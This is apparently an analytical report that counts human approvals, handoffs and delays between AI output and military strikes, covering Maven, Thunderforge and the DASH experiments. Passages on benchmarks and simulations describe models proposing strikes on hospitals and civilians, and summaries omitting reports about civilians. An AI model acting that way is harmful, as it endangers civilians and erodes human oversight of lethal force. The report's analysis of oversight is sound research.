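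Some targets are urgent enough that the joint force commander accepts a higher risk to hit them quickly. Only this commander can put a target, or a set of targets, in that class. The decision adds an approval if the commander makes it for this particular launcher after the drone has found it. If the commander designated all such launchers before the operation, that is a standing authorization and doesn't add an approval. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend making as many decisions as possible in advance, and giving the authority to attack to whichever command post has the best information and a direct link to the crews. Both practices save time and reduce the number of people who decide after the launcher appears.

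The aircraft may need permission to change course. The air commander can redirect aircraft assigned to joint air operations and can delegate that authority to a mission commander on the ground or in a control aircraft. If the aircraft belong to another force, that force's commander has to agree. That commander is usually deciding whether the force can spare the aircraft, so the agreement counts as an approval of the strike only if the commander also learns what the target is.

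The process is shortest when the crew of one aircraft can find, identify and attack the launcher with their own equipment. The manual describes a "much abbreviated coordination and approval process" for this case, and the crew may be the only people who decide. The count for dynamic targeting therefore starts at one and normally goes up to four: an officer who validates the target, another who approves the attack, and a mission commander and a crew who can both see the target.

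A force cannot avoid the three-day wait by treating every target this way. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that commanders hold back only a few aircraft for such calls, too few to strike dozens of targets that suddenly become important. Commanders have wanted a faster deliberate cycle since long before there were language models to speed it up. One of the two writers saw General Tommy Franks, who led the 2003 invasion of Iraq, grow frustrated at waiting three or four days for strikes on targets his staff had already prepared.

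### An Army artillery mission

Army units usually follow four steps called decide, detect, deliver and assess. In the first, staff decide which kinds of targets to look for, where to look and how to attack them. Sensors and observers then search for those targets, and units fire on what they find in accordance with the commander's guidance. The commander's main decision can therefore come before anybody has seen a specific target, which makes it a standing authorization. Any approval of a specific target has to come after it is sighted and before units fire.

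The Joint Chiefs of Staff only outline this method and do not list who must agree to each mission, so the artillery count is based on how a fire mission ordinarily runs and is less certain than the counts for aircraft. An observer describes the launcher and reports its position. Headquarters staff compare the report with the commander's priorities and check for friendly troops nearby. An authorized officer approves the mission, a fire direction center works out the settings for the guns, and the crews fire.

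The officer who approves the mission counts as one approval. If a separate targeting officer has to validate the launcher first, that counts as another. The person who checks for friendly troops does not count if they see only a position on a map, and neither do gun crews who receive only firing data. In the example of the invented artillery unit, the count begins when the analyst puts the launcher into the target folder, so the baseline is two approvals, from the targeting officer and the commander.

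The count starts from the observer's report, so the report itself is not an approval, but the observer may give one later. An observer can ask the gun crews to load, aim and wait for the command to fire. That command is an approval, made by someone looking at the target. If the crews instead fire as soon as they are ready, the observer can still call a halt, but this is only a veto. The wording of the observer's first message can therefore determine whether there are two approvals or three.

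### The three paths compared

The ranges in the table start when a person first proposes the target. They leave out the extra approvals for sensitive, restricted or no-strike targets, and the joint force commander's designation of a target as urgent.

| Path | People who may approve | Approvals | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned air strike | Nominating commander, validation board, chief of the targeting effects team, joint force commander, air commander, mission commander, aircrew | 1 to 7, with 3 or 4 before takeoff as a working figure | 36 to 84 hours from nomination for the day's order, plus any earlier work on the target |
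| Dynamic air strike | Validating officer, officer who approves the attack, mission commander, aircrew | 1 to 4 | Usually within the current 24-hour period, sometimes minutes |
| Artillery mission | Targeting officer, officer who approves the mission, observer if the guns wait for a command | 1 to 3 | No fixed clock, often minutes after the sighting |

On all three paths, one person's approval can be enough. A planned strike still has much more staff work behind it, and many more people who might notice a mistake and tell someone with the power to act on it. When only one person approves the strike, the advantage of planning comes from advice and time, which a count of approvals does not measure.

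Doctrine gives too little detail to count software handoffs, so an investigator would have to trace them at the headquarters concerned. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that staff have done most of the recent work on the target list in spreadsheets and slides, which different commands struggle to keep consistent. A commander may therefore approve a version that lacks a recent correction. The national target database, by contrast, continuously copies its entries among hundreds of nodes, so both corrections and errors can spread quickly.

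To apply the baseline to a model, an investigator subtracts every approval given before the model's output. Suppose a model writes a new description of the depot 30 hours before execution, after the board has validated the depot and the joint force commander has approved the list. That leaves at most three approvals, from the air commander, the mission commander and the crew. If the air commander sees only a graphic of the forces involved and the weapon is a cruise missile, nobody is left who could both recognize an error in the description and stop the strike.

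## Summaries of intelligence and proposed courses of action

The earliest step in the kill chain where staff usually use a language model is summarizing intelligence. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, a Pentagon spokesperson said Maven can sift large libraries of reports and draft summaries of them. Staff have good reason to want this help. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, as saying that before such tools people spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analyzing it.

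The model may summarize reports, answer questions about them, or look for patterns in thousands of computer-vision detections, and each task has its own typical mistake. A summary can leave out a crucial report. An answer depends on the question, so an analyst who asks for evidence of rockets at a building may get a correct list that doesn't mention the families next door. A pattern such as "trucks arrive here every Tuesday night" is the hardest to check, because no single report contains it and a reader would have to go back through the detections.

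The volume of text limits how much people can check. During the 38-day air war against Iran, Maven's usage reached about 20 billion tokens in a day, according to the spokesperson. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The figure covers routine staff work as well as targeting, and it probably includes documents the models took in as well as text they wrote. Even so, no headquarters staff could have read more than a small fraction of it. The Pentagon declined to give examples of what this usage produced.

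### Tracing a summary to a strike

Suppose an analyst gives a model forty reports about the rocket depot. Thirty-nine describe trucks, crates and guards. In the other, an informant says that the guards' families have moved into the building behind the depot. The model writes that the site stores rockets and that observers have seen only military personnel there. The table traces this summary through the planned air cycle. The times and software are invented, but the order of the decisions follows US doctrine.

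| Hours before the strike day begins | Event | Entry in the count |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | The model finishes its summary | Delay begins |
| 69 | An analyst, free to discard the summary, pastes it into the target folder | Approval, and a handoff by hand |
| 62 | The validation board reads the folder and validates the depot | Approval |
| 62 | The folder software copies the entry to the joint target list | Automatic handoff |
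| 50 | The land commander nominates the depot, and staff retype the entry into a spreadsheet | Approval, and a handoff by hand |
| 38 | The joint force commander approves the list, which has a line on each target, and staff enter it into the air planning software | Approval, and a handoff by hand |
| 26 | The air commander approves an attack plan that names the depot | Approval |
| 12 | The planning software sends the mission to the flying unit | Automatic handoff |
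| 1 | The unit's software loads the coordinates into the aircraft, which passes them to the bomb | Two automatic handoffs |
| Six hours into the day | The crew drops the bomb through cloud, and it hits the depot | Execution step without target information; delay ends |

Five people or boards could have stopped this strike. The number could reach eight if the chief of the targeting effects team, the mission commander and the crew could also have recognized and rejected the target. More approvals normally follow a summary than any of the other three uses.

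The high count can mislead, though. None of the four approvers after the analyst has to read the forty reports. The board reads the summary, and the joint force commander reads a line that somebody condensed from it. The staff who estimate collateral damage don't know about the families either. The analyst was best placed to find the informant's report, but used the model to avoid reading all forty.

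### Interpretation before approval

Davidovic argues that human judgment has lost most of its influence by the time anyone signs off on a strike. However governments define human judgment over the use of force, it should at a minimum be part of the explanation for why a force struck one target rather than another. That explanation usually lies in the evidence and how somebody interpreted it. If a language-model agent selects and interprets the evidence, the person who signs reasons only about what the agent passed on. That person's signature, though required for the strike, then explains very little about why the target was chosen.

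Davidovic compares this to a police officer who tells a prosecutor that the accused owns the right type of gun and that someone similar was near the scene, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor makes the formal decision to file the charge, but anyone who later asks why an innocent person faced trial would look at what the officer left out.

The argument is about agents that gather and combine data, which have much more freedom than a model summarizing forty reports that an analyst chose. An agent might get different counts of the trucks in a convoy from drone film, a foot patrol and an intercepted fuel request, decide what the difference means, and pass on one conclusion. It can split a commander's goal into smaller goals and reorder them as events change. It can draw on its memory of earlier missions, so it may treat two situations differently when they look identical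 to the officer in charge. In the depot example, the informant's report was at least in the analyst's pile. An agent that chose its own reports could have dropped it before the analyst knew it existed.

One objection to Davidovic's argument is that people exercise judgment earlier, when they design and test the agent. Davidovic replies that an agent that rewrites its goals and memory during a mission produces results too far from anything its developers or commander intended. Another objection is that people could supervise the agent as it works. Davidovic thinks the volume of processing would make this impossible without another AI system, which would also have to do some interpreting. Davidovic uses the prosecutor example to answer a third objection, that a human still makes the final decision.

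A harder objection is that commanders have always relied on evidence that other people selected. A general who read a staff officer's one-page brief in 1991 didn't see what the officer had left out either. If depending on someone else's selection makes an approval ineffectual, many approvals were ineffectual long before language models. Davidovic could reply that the staff officer's judgment was still human and that an investigator could question the officer about it. That is a good answer if the purpose of human judgment is to hold someone responsible. For preventing wrongful strikes, it matters more how often officers and models each leave out something vital, and whether anyone later in the process can notice.

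### Opening the original reports

An approver who can open the original sources depends less on the model. Maven should make them easier to check because, according to CSIS, it puts the sources on one map and lets users move between them. Suppose every sentence in the depot summary links to the reports behind it.

Links to the source reports help an approver catch false statements. If the summary gives the wrong building, an approver who opens the cited report will see the right one. Links are poor at revealing omissions, because they lead only to the reports that the model used. The sentence about military personnel might link to ten accurate sightings of guards. To find the families, the approver would have to search all the reports or look at a list of those that the summary doesn't cite. Such a list would be easy to produce, and an officer could scan forty titles in a minute or two. The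 list would help much less with a pattern drawn from thousands of detections.

Davidovic's conclusion is therefore convincing for approvers who see only what the model selected, but much weaker for approvers who can search everything and have time to. Next to the count, an investigator should record how many approvers could open the original reports and, if the software keeps a log, how many did. The depot strike might have five approvals even though only one person opened any of the reports.

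The original reports can also be wrong. Breaking Defense noted that out-of-date intelligence reportedly caused the strike on the school in Minab. An approver who checks a summary against an old report may confirm the old mistake.

Davidovic considers a ban on these agents unrealistic and instead recommends better testing, some control software that no language model interprets, and limits on how far human judgment may be from the outcome. Approvals and handoffs are one way to express such a limit. But adding a sixth officer who reads the same summary would do little to address Davidovic's concern. Having one person read the original reports before the summary enters the target folder would help more.

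### Measured omissions and errors

The Pentagon appears not to have published an error rate for Maven's summaries, so the closest measurements come from other fields. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check notes that a language model wrote from medical consultations. The rate was 1.47% for invented statements and 3.45% for omissions. If intelligence summaries follow the same pattern, omissions are the more common mistake, and links to sources do not reveal them.

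Models also drop qualifications. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models tended to state results more broadly than the researchers had, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. In a direct comparison, the models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as people's to contain broad generalizations. In a target folder, "two trucks stopped at the building on Monday" could become "trucks use the building", which sounds like much stronger evidence of a depot. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the rates are only a rough guide to how current models perform.

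Intelligence reports also contradict each other more often than a set of medical notes does. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how models cope with this when they plan military operations. It uses 136 scenarios built from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. With the full text, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.84 out of 1 for the quality of its decisions. Its score fell to 0.74 when the researchers removed 40% of the information, and to 0.48 when they replaced 40% with conflicting reports from seemingly credible sources. Models often picked one version and ignored the contradiction. When information was missing, they tended to rely on the simple figures that remained, such as troop numbers, rather than become more cautious or ask for clarification.

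These scores are for plans, so they don't give an error rate for summaries. But if a model's summary resolves a disagreement in the originals without mentioning it, the approver won't see a sign of doubt that might have led them to open those originals.

For the depot summary, the usual path is 5 / 7 (4) / 76 h. The shortest path is more likely to involve an urgent target. Suppose the invented artillery unit adds an assistant to its folder software, so that the targeting officer can search the intercepts through it. The unit's orders already let this officer send an urgent strike order straight to the guns. The officer asks the assistant where the launcher is, reads the answer and sends the order, and no analyst has to handle the text. This path is 1 / 1 (1) / 7 min, and nobody on it has to open an original report.

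### Campaign plans and Thunderforge

A course of action can be a plan for months of fighting or a choice of aircraft for one target. A campaign plan goes from the staff to the commander and then out to subordinate headquarters as orders, and any target in it must still go through the targeting process. A strike option on a targeting screen may need only one person to accept it. Officials call both of them courses of action, so it is hard to tell from the term how many approvals follow.

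The best-known US project for campaign planning is Thunderforge. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) reported that in March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's outreach office to technology companies, chose Scale AI to lead the project. DefenseScoop (2025) listed its main parts as Scale AI's agents, Anduril's Lattice software and Microsoft's language models. The first users are the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Defense One (2025) quoted the official purposes as "campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment", all of which come well before any individual strike. The unit also wants Thunderforge to draft plans and orders and to test courses of action in automated wargames.

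Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* reports that Indo-Pacific Command planned to bring Thunderforge into its annual Pacific Sentry exercise, in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. Scale AI promises that the agents will work "always under human oversight", a phrase as vague as "in the loop".

Evidence on Thunderforge's performance is limited. *Media Monitor* (2026) relayed a claim in October that planning teams using AI agents finished mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with work at least as good. The item describes the testing as independent but doesn't name the tester, and it promotes an eBook from Scale AI, so the figure is best treated as a vendor's claim. Mission analysis is an early part of planning, in which staff work out what a task requires. Finishing it sooner doesn't remove any approval steps. Commanders could spend the time saved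 examining the plan, or they could set an earlier deadline.

The commander's signature on a campaign plan counts as an approval if the plan names and describes the depot, but not if the plan only orders aircraft to cut the supply of rockets in the north. A commander who approves the plan and later the target list still counts only once.

Faulty reasoning in a plan can be harder to catch than a wrong target. A model might wrongly infer that the enemy keeps most of its rockets in towns. Staff would then look for depots in towns, and each officer who reviewed a building would ask whether it looked like a depot but would have no reason to ask why they were searching towns.

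### Strike options and the DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested strike options in experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the first, a two-week event in Las Vegas in April 2025. In each sprint, software developers build tools for one part of the job of directing air battles, working beside the officers who do that job. The scenarios are simulated.

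In DASH 2, held in the summer of 2025, crews chose the best available weapon for a target that somebody had already identified. Six company teams and one military team first watched crews do this without help. The teams then built their tools, and the organizers compared crews with and without the tools. DASH 3, in September, covered fuller courses of action, with routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. Officers from Canada and the United Kingdom took part.

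| Experiment and source | With AI tools | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, Pentagon account | Under 10 seconds; 30 times as many options; accuracy about equal to people's | No separate figures |
| DASH 2, a general's account | About 8 seconds; 10 options, some of them not viable | About 16 minutes; 3 options |
| DASH 3, Air Force account | Under 1 minute; 97% of options viable for the best tools | About 19 minutes; 48% of options viable |

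The Pentagon's figures for DASH 2 come from the U.S. Department of War's press release *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). The general is Robert Claude of the Space Force, who spoke to The War Zone for *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Claude was more cautious than the press release and gave the example of a tool that proposed an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. According to the press release, one change to an algorithm would in one case have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

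The DASH 3 result looks much better, but the comparison favors the machines. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) gives 97% for the best tools and 48% for people in general, but no average for all the tools or result for the best crews. It also doesn't explain how the judges defined a viable option or how many they scored. The simulation didn't fully include weather, which had led a tool into error in DASH 2. Organizers announced weather effects such as closed airfields by hand, so the 97% can't show that the tools had learned to allow for cloud. One participant, Ashley Nguyen, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and a good place to start.

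It is also unclear how many of the tools used language models. The program's director, John Ohlund, told Henley that the team had seen no hallucinations, and warned that language models might not know military jargon. His remarks suggest that at least some of the tools used language models, but the scores do not separate those tools from the others.

Even a perfect viability score would not show whether the target is right, which is the most important question. Aircraft with enough fuel, the right bomb and a safe route can reach a school as easily as a depot. A person who accepts a strike option checks the target only if the screen shows the evidence for choosing it as well as the route and the weapon.

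There can also be too many options for a person to review. Two companies in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A person reviewing one company's solutions in the same time would have less than 0.6 seconds for each. In practice, software would have to rank the solutions and show the officer only the top few, which would limit what the officer could choose. The officer's choice counts as an approval only if the officer can reject all the options. Otherwise, the choice determines how the strike happens but cannot stop it.

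In May 2026 the Air Force connected several of these tools in an experiment. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026) reported that one tool identified objects, another matched weapons to them, and a third produced courses of action. Different teams built the tools, and an Air Force program moved the data between them. Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said the team completed five or six taskings in the time that one had taken a week earlier. If nobody checks the results between the tools, each connection is an automatic handoff. If the first tool labeled a bus as a launcher, the officer could receive that label with a suitable bomb and a well-planned route, and the agreement between the tools would make the label look more reliable than it was.

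These tools may soon be used in operations. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026), published after another DASH sprint ended in September 2026, reports that the Air Force designed the program so that successful tools could move to classified networks for operational use. It gives no new figures for speed or viability.

### What models propose in simulated wars

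DASH measured whether options would work, and two academic studies looked at whether models would propose unlawful ones. WARBENCH asked nine models to write a course of action for each of its scenarios, many of which involve legal limits, such as those protecting civilians or certain buildings. Its legal compliance score is the share of these limits that a model respected.

| Models in WARBENCH | Legal compliance |
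|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92%, 88.5%, 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B, Llama 4 Maverick | 82.2%, 79%, 75.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Phi-3 Mini, Llama 3.2 3B | 38.5%, 35%, 31% |

The models in the bottom row are small enough to run on a laptop, which matters to units that can't rely on a network connection. Compressing them to run faster made them worse, and the compliance of Llama 3.2 3B fell from 31% to 7.5% at the strongest compression. The small models often ordered strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected. The large commercial models made subtler mistakes, such as misjudging whether the expected harm to civilians was proportionate to the military gain. These better models make fewer errors, but an officer who only glances at a strike option is less likely to catch them. The officer is likely to notice the word "hospital"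 but could easily accept a poor judgment of proportionality.

The scoring has a weakness because the three language models that judged the answers were also among the nine models under test. They used checklists written by military law experts. Li and colleagues compared judges with human experts on 27 scenarios, and these three agreed with the experts in 85% to 93% of cases. That agreement gives confidence in the large gaps between the rows, but not in a difference of three or four points within a row. The study also found that an easy change, having models reason in writing before they answered, raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points. An approver could read that reasoning too.

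In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had models act over 14 turns instead of answering once. Each simulation put six fictional countries, all run by the same model, in a crisis. Each country could take up to three actions a turn from a list of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to airstrikes. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1.

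All three models attacked civilian targets in some simulations. Gemini did so in about one simulation in six, GPT-4o in about one in three, and LLaMA in two out of three. LLaMA averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation, out of as many as 252 actions by the six countries. For attacks on civilian sites and on sites with both civilian and military uses, the average estimate of civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. If this carries over to real planning, a model's later proposals may be more harmful to civilians than the early ones an officer approved without trouble.

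There are good reasons not to read these percentages as forecasts. Half of the actions on the list were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression, and the study had no human comparison group. The models played national leaders with nobody to overrule them, whereas a planning tool makes proposals to staff. Newer models have also surpassed all three. The choice of model made a bigger difference than the region of the crisis, and that finding is more likely to last. A force that changes the model in its planning software may change how often approvers see an unlawful option, even though the number of approvals stays the same.

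The count for a course of action depends on which kind the model writes. In the table below, the validation board has already approved the depot as a target when the model drafts the campaign plan, so the board's decision isn't counted. The officer's decision to validate the launcher isn't counted either, because it comes before the model proposes how to strike it. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that battle managers prepare options for a commander to choose from, so the usual path for a strike option includes both a battle manager and a commander. The handoffs and delays are again invented examples.

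| Course of action | Path | Approvers | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign plan that names the depot | Usual | Staff planner, joint force commander, land commander, air commander | 4 / 7 (4) / 3 weeks |
| Campaign plan that names the depot | Shortest | Staff planner, and an air commander who also approves the target list | 2 / 5 (4) / 4 days |
| Strike option for the launcher | Usual | Battle manager, officer who approves the attack | 2 / 2 (2) / 25 min |
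| Strike option for the launcher | Shortest | One officer with authority to attack, who accepts the option on the screen | 1 / 2 (2) / 6 min |

The shortest path for the campaign plan assumes that the joint force commander saw only a briefing that named no individual targets. An aircrew that can see the target and hold fire adds one approval to any of the four paths.

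## Target nominations

The DASH 2 crews received targets that somebody else had already identified. In Maven, a target nomination can begin with a computer-vision detection or a written report, such as one about an intercepted call that places the launcher at the farm. A person decides to nominate the object, an entry for it appears on a shared target board, and other people may then validate it and approve the strike.

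### From a detection to the target board

Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, a targeting officer in the Army corps that did much of Maven's early testing, described this workflow in the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, written in about mid-2023. After a satellite passes over an area, computer-vision software searches the images for objects such as rocket launchers, towed guns and radars. Its detections appear on Maven's map for the whole staff at once. An intelligence officer and the imagery analysts then vet and validate them against three documents that the commander has already approved: a list of the most valuable types of target, standards for selecting targets, and guidance on attacking them. The detections then go to Maven's Target Workbench, where they receive a priority, and from there to the artillery's fire-control software or over a data link to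 other forces.

The three documents are standing authorizations, because the commander signed them before anyone saw this launcher. The intelligence officer's validation is an approval if the launcher's nomination cannot proceed without it.

The analysts' review of the detections is harder to classify. Analysts accept or reject each detection, partly so that developers can improve the software. But everyone on the staff can see a detection as soon as it appears, perhaps before an analyst reviews it. If an officer can nominate an unreviewed detection, the strike doesn't depend on the analyst, so the review doesn't count as an approval. An investigator can settle this by trying to nominate a detection that no analyst has accepted.

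The workflow also includes getting permission to strike. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the corps's version of Maven passes a strike request up the chain of command for approval. How many people that involves depends on the unit's orders.

### Stanley's demonstration

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, demonstrated a newer version in March 2026 at AIPCon 9, a Palantir conference. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) dates the talk to March 12. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI* has a transcript and describes the screens. A Business Insider article reposted in Awesome Capital's *Palantir's Project Maven and how the AI tool helps the military* (2026) adds some details.

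Stanley started with a map that combined several data feeds, including satellite images and flight tracking, which users can switch on and off. The demonstration narrowed the possible targets to one car in a parking lot. Stanley explained that a user moves a detection into the targeting workflow with a "left click, right click, left click". The right click opens a menu with the entry "Nominate to board".

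The target then became a card on a board with seven columns: deliberate, dynamic, pending pairing, paired, in execution, pending BDA (battle damage assessment) and complete. The software ranked the available weapons and put a Stryker, an armored vehicle with a heavy machine gun, at the top. After the weapon was chosen, Stanley turned to the step of acting on the target and pointed to combat footage of a strike. A last panel showed the target as destroyed.

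| Step on the screen | What it does | Entry in the count |
|---|---|---|
| Switch data feeds on or off | Changes the view | None |
| Left click on the detection | Selects it | None |
| Right click | Opens a menu | None |
| Left click on "Nominate to board" | Creates a card for the target | Approval, if the user can see the target and decline to nominate it |
| Move the card to another column | Changes its status | None, unless another person has to validate the target first |
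| Select the Stryker | Matches a weapon to the target | Approval only if a different person does this, sees the target and can reject every option |
| Order the strike | Sends the task to the Stryker | Approval only if this is another person who sees the target |
| Read the damage panel | Records the result | None, because the weapon has already struck |

If one person nominates the car, chooses the weapon and orders the strike, the count is one approval, however many clicks it takes. If a different person does each, the count can be three. A gunner who sees the car through the vehicle's sight and is free to hold fire would add a fourth.

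The demonstration doesn't show which of these counts applies in a real unit. Flecto's commentary describes a person approving each stage, but Stanley doesn't mention approvals in the transcript, and none of the seven column titles means "validated" or "approved". However, Stanley said that each column involves a different kind of decision, so moving a card may require a check that the audience didn't see.

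The number of human decisions may depend on who is logged in. Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain* (2026), which relies on public demonstrations and training material, reports that once an officer has picked a weapon, the software either sends the package to another officer for approval or moves it straight to execution, depending on the user. Probasco likewise notes that Maven can adapt its screens and access to each user's role. An investigator therefore needs the permission settings as well as the written orders, since an administrator could remove an approval step by changing one account.

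### One system in place of eight or nine

Maven replaced eight or nine systems. A target that passed through all of them in turn would have gone through seven or eight handoffs. Stanley did not say that every target took that route, so eight is an upper limit. Maven's single shared record removes these handoffs from the count.

The remaining handoffs occur where a detection enters Maven from a separate vision program and where a strike order leaves it for the software that controls the weapon. Chabrier-Montijo describes a January 2023 exercise in which the corps sent targets from Maven to an artillery brigade's fire-control system for a live shoot. The corps also sent a track from Maven through an air operations center, and a B-52 dropped live bombs. By the counting rules, the artillery path had two handoffs and the bomber path had at least three.

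Merging systems can also remove approvals. If an analyst is free to discard a detection instead of transferring it, that approval is lost when software takes over the transfer. The formal permissions can remain, because the software can send the request to the same officers as before.

A shared record can also make a mistaken nomination look better supported than it is, because several officers who see the same launcher on their screens are all looking at a single entry.

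### Computer vision detects and a person nominates

This is the best-documented way for a target to reach the board, and both Chabrier-Montijo and Stanley described it. It needs no language model, so the count of human decisions starts at the detection. That count serves as a comparison for cases where a model writes something.

Manson told Hendrix that the first algorithms sent to Somalia processed each frame of drone video separately, so their marks flickered on and off. The algorithms also marked so many things that the analysts soon stopped using them. After the team adjusted how it used the software, an algorithm marked a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed.

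An approver can check a detection by looking at the picture. If a bus has been marked as a launcher, anyone who knows what a launcher looks like can reject it. This check is weaker when the object is a building, because a depot and a school can look alike from above.

The shortest path has one approval. Palantir representatives told Rozouvan (2026), writing in *Special Report*, in May that a person can approve a target and leave the software to complete the link from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier did this with a phone or tablet. The representatives also described sending a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer, after which the pilot only has to release the missile. If nobody approved the target earlier and the pilot sees only coordinates, that path has no approvals.

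### A language model ranks targets that people nominated

If staff nominate sixty targets and then ask a language model to rank them by importance, the count of human decisions starts at the ranking, so it leaves out the sixty nominations and any earlier validation.

According to Klare, who gives no source for this claim, commanders can use Maven with Claude to generate target lists by category, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. Accounts of the Iran war tend not to separate proposing targets from ranking them, so it is hard to tell whether a model sorted a list that people had made or one it had helped to make.

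An approver who confirms that the first entry is a launcher has checked the target but not the ranking. To check the ranking, the approver would have to compare that entry with others further down.

### A language model proposes targets

A model might instead answer a request such as "list the missile sites in this area that we have not struck". If its answer includes a place that nobody had nominated, the model has proposed a target. A person or a program still has to put the entry on the board.

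The evidence for such nominations in Iran comes mainly from two newspapers and their unnamed sources. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that listed "target identification" among Central Command's uses of Claude, along with intelligence assessments and simulated battles. The Washington Post, citing two people, reported that "Maven, powered by Claude" had suggested hundreds of targets, according to a passage quoted by the blogger Reece (2026). The opening of the same report, republished in The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), cites three people familiar with the system on its role in real-time targeting and prioritization. According to another excerpt, on the link blog skybrian, "the system" had generated proposed targets, tracked logistics and summarized intelligence.

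This wording leaves open whether Claude or other software came up with the targets. *Kill Chain* argues that language models do not detect targets, process radar or match weapons, and that Maven uses them to summarize documents and answer questions. This is probably right about detection, but answering a question can amount to proposing a target, as when a user asks for the ten most dangerous sites still standing and gets a ranked list. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration described by CSIS, an analyst asked an AI assistant about the battlefield, received courses of action and moved parts of the plan forward in the same program. The demonstration was fictional, but a user could move an answer about targets forward in a similar way.

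Manson has separately reported that Central Command used both computer vision and Claude through Maven. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. "Process" could mean proposing a target, ranking it or filling in its folder. The fivefold increase matches the anonymous official's estimate, so the two figures may share a source.

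Claude probably helped staff compile or rank lists of targets in Iran. The public evidence doesn't show that it originated any particular target.

### What officials and the companies confirmed

Officials confirmed much less than the newspapers reported. The Defense Department, citing operational security, declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether it was still using Claude, including in Iran. Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Inquirer or Business Insider. The Pentagon also did not immediately respond to Business Insider, which could not independently confirm that Maven contained Claude.

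On March 11 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that "a variety of advanced AI tools" helped staff sift through data. Manson pointed out that the command had not named Maven. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told reporters in March that the company's products were "integrated with Anthropic", according to CSIS. His statement supports the reports that Claude was in Maven, but it doesn't show what Claude wrote.

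The most formal statement concerns a different model, Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. In June 2026, Stanley told a federal court in Mississippi in a sworn declaration, which Task & Purpose confirmed is authentic, that Maven was using a government version of Grok. Common Dreams reported that this model had "enabled" US forces to hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours, but in the sentence quoted in Dawn's *Musk’s Grok used to plot strikes against Iran, US govt reveals*, Stanley credited Maven. CSIS wrote after the war had begun that Anthropic's models had powered Maven's language tools until then, so it is doubtful that Grok played much part in the early strikes.

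Cooper and Palantir both promised that people make the final decision. Cooper's promise, quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, covers "what to shoot and what not to shoot and when to shoot". According to Bivens, in *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death*, Palantir's head of UK and European operations told the BBC that a human always makes the ultimate decision and added, "That's the current setup". If the person who decides can see information about the target, Cooper and Palantir have committed to at least one approval, but not to a second.

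### The counts for nominations

Suppose the invented artillery unit moves its target folders and strike orders into one shared system with a built-in language model. The guns keep their own software, and the vision program is separate too. The delays are again invented.

| Case | Path | Approvers | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision detects, a person nominates | Usual | Analyst who nominates, targeting officer, commander | 3 / 2 (2) / 45 min |
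| Computer vision detects, a person nominates | Shortest | Targeting officer who nominates the launcher and orders the strike | 1 / 2 (2) / 6 min |
| Language model ranks people's nominations | Usual | Targeting officer, commander | 2 / 1 (1) / 40 min |
| Language model ranks people's nominations | Shortest | Targeting officer who takes the top entry and orders the strike | 1 / 1 (1) / 5 min |
| Language model proposes a target | Usual | Analyst who accepts the proposal, targeting officer, commander | 3 / 1 (1) / 50 min |
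| Language model proposes a target | Shortest | Targeting officer who accepts the proposal and orders the strike | 1 / 1 (1) / 7 min |

If the model can add its own cards to the board, the number of approvals a proposal usually needs falls to two. The minimum falls to zero where a standing authorization also lets the software send the order.

More people stand between a model's output and the strike when an air strike is planned. Suppose the land commander's staff ask a model which validated targets to nominate for an air tasking order, and it suggests the depot 51 hours before the strike day. The land commander, the joint force commander and the air commander still have to agree. With the same software and timing as in the earlier depot example, the triple is 3 / 5 (3) / 57 h.

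A detected target and one proposed by a model can go through the same number of approvals, but the proposed one can be much harder to check. A person approving a detected launcher can see the launcher in the picture. If a model proposes a building as a communications node, the picture may show only a roof, and the claim depends on reports the approver hasn't read.

### Targets that nobody examines

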